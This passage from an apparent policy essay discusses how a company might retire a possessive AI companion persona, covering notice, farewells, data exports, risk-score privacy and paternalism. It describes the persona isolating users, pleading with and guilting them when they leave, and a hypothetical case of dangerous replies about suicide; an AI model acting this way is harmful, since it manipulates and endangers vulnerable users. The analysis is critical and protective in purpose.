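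The low vulnerability rating may be an underestimate, because a persona that discourages friendships may have left some users with nobody else to talk to. The company should plan as if the rating were high and offer human support to everyone, so that nobody has to be flagged as fragile to get it.

The harm in this case builds up over months, so 30 days' notice is defensible, though the exact length is a judgement because no study has compared different notice periods. The company should immediately close the persona to new users and replace its pleading when someone says goodbye with a fixed, friendly reply. Otherwise, the persona would keep making people feel guilty for another month.

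The company itself should make the announcement, by email as well as in the app, because people who rarely open the app would otherwise miss it. It should give the reason without suggesting that users are ill. If the decision is final, the company should say so, since false hope could keep people trying to get the persona back.

Users should be able to download all their conversations at once, and for another 90 days after the chat closes. The company should withhold the instructions it wrote for the persona, because they might reproduce the possessive behaviour in another app. During the 30 days, users could carry on as before, set a shrinking daily limit or stop immediately.

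A live farewell would be risky with a persona that begs people to stay. Users could instead write a last letter and receive a short closing message that staff wrote and checked, or skip the farewell.

Some harm would remain even if all this went well. Relational discontinuity, which Do and colleagues linked to a larger rise in suicidal expression, is the one factor the company cannot lower. Some users would spend another month with a companion that was isolating them. Others would lose a companion that helped them and had never pressured them. A few would use their conversations to rebuild the persona in an app with weaker safeguards, where the first company could no longer protect them.

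The plan would have to change if the persona encouraged suicide. Suppose 200 users a week talked to it about suicide and it replied dangerously to one in 50 of them. Thirty days' notice would allow about 17 dangerous conversations, and a filter that caught 90% of them would still let through about two. The company should end live chat the day it discovers the problem. It could still explain its decision, keep the download available, accept farewell letters and offer support, because none of these requires the persona to keep talking.

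### What farewells and transfers might do

Even a gentle farewell might strengthen a user's belief that the companion is a person who is dying. In *Don't Make Your AI Beg*, the blogger sphill33 argues that telling a model about one's grief invites it to express grief in return. A model that adapts to its user's tone may express sorrow it otherwise would not have, and the user may then feel guilty for leaving. The blogger suggests taking the grief to other people, such as a friend or a stranger who has had the same loss, but acknowledges that this is harder than it sounds.

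This is a good argument against an unscripted farewell, but a weak one against letting people mark the ending. A letter or a message from the company makes fewer claims about what the companion feels than an unscripted farewell does. A company retiring a harmless persona could compare the options by randomly offering users a live goodbye, a written one or none, then asking three months later how they were and whether they were still trying to recreate the persona.

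Exports could help some users but prolong dependence in others. A woman interviewed by Sixth Tone after Doubao's closures wanted platforms to offer ways to mourn, save memories and move characters elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues also think a saved history can help someone adjust. But saved conversations kept some Reddit users in the cycle of failed repairs that Poonsiriwong and colleagues found, by giving them material for another attempt.

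How much a company helps users move a companion elsewhere should depend on why it is removing the companion. If it is closing a harmless companion to save money, it has no protective reason to make the move difficult, and should provide the character's description as well as the conversations. If the persona itself is dangerous, the company can reasonably decline to help rebuild it. In both cases, users should get a copy of what they wrote, even if some users will use the text unwisely.

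### The price of watching for danger

A company can spot signs of risk only by examining private conversations, and the records it keeps may still exist after its good intentions have changed. US states objecting to Character.AI's sale said the company held data on more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. According to *Character.AI pleite* (Cornelißen, 2026), the states said this data included conversations about self-harm and suicide, and risk scores that internal software had assigned to individual users.

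Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale of Character.AI over concerns about children's privacy. According to 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026), minors' accounts and data will not go to the buyer. That protects their privacy, but teenagers who have not saved their old conversations may lose them.

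A risk score that helps a company respond to someone in danger does much less to protect them a year later, and by then it may be for sale. Companies could delete these scores within days and keep only anonymous totals. They could also ask adults for permission before monitoring them for dependence, which is rarely an emergency, and reserve automatic detection for immediate danger to life. Some people who need help would decline, but monitoring everyone would also miss people if it made them stop confiding in their companions.

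### Which of these designs are still paternalistic

Helen has consented to any limit she sets herself, so it isn't paternalistic. Neither is a check-in she can cancel. Telling her about changes in advance and letting her export her data don't restrict her. A pause when she seems suicidal does override her briefly, but it is the mild kind of paternalism Feinberg accepted, as long as the company uses the pause to find out what she wants.

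Whether "scaffold then fade" leaves users a say depends on when they agree to it. Someone who signs up for a 12-week programme has chosen the ending. If a company introduced the same fading after two years of unlimited companionship, it would be deciding for Helen that she ought to need the companion less.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn designers against paternalism, but two of their principles come close to it. If every companion treated role-play as practice and steered people towards human friends, companions would promote one idea of a good life, even to users who had considered and rejected it. The same design would be unobjectionable as a mode that users could turn on. Many users probably would turn it on, since some already use companions to rehearse difficult conversations.

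Removing Adrian is harder to classify. It isn't paternalistic towards contented users if the company is trying to protect others. But it is paternalistic towards those others if they know Adrian is possessive and want to stay.

The choices in the plan for Adrian also give users a say only in how the relationship ends. To give them a say in whether it ends, the company would have to consult them before deciding. It could ask a random sample of Adrian's users, along with people who had already left because of the persona's behaviour, whether they would rather have a more reserved version or none at all. The company might still have to overrule the majority for safety, but it might also learn that many users disliked the possessiveness and would gladly keep a persona without it, even if it were duller.
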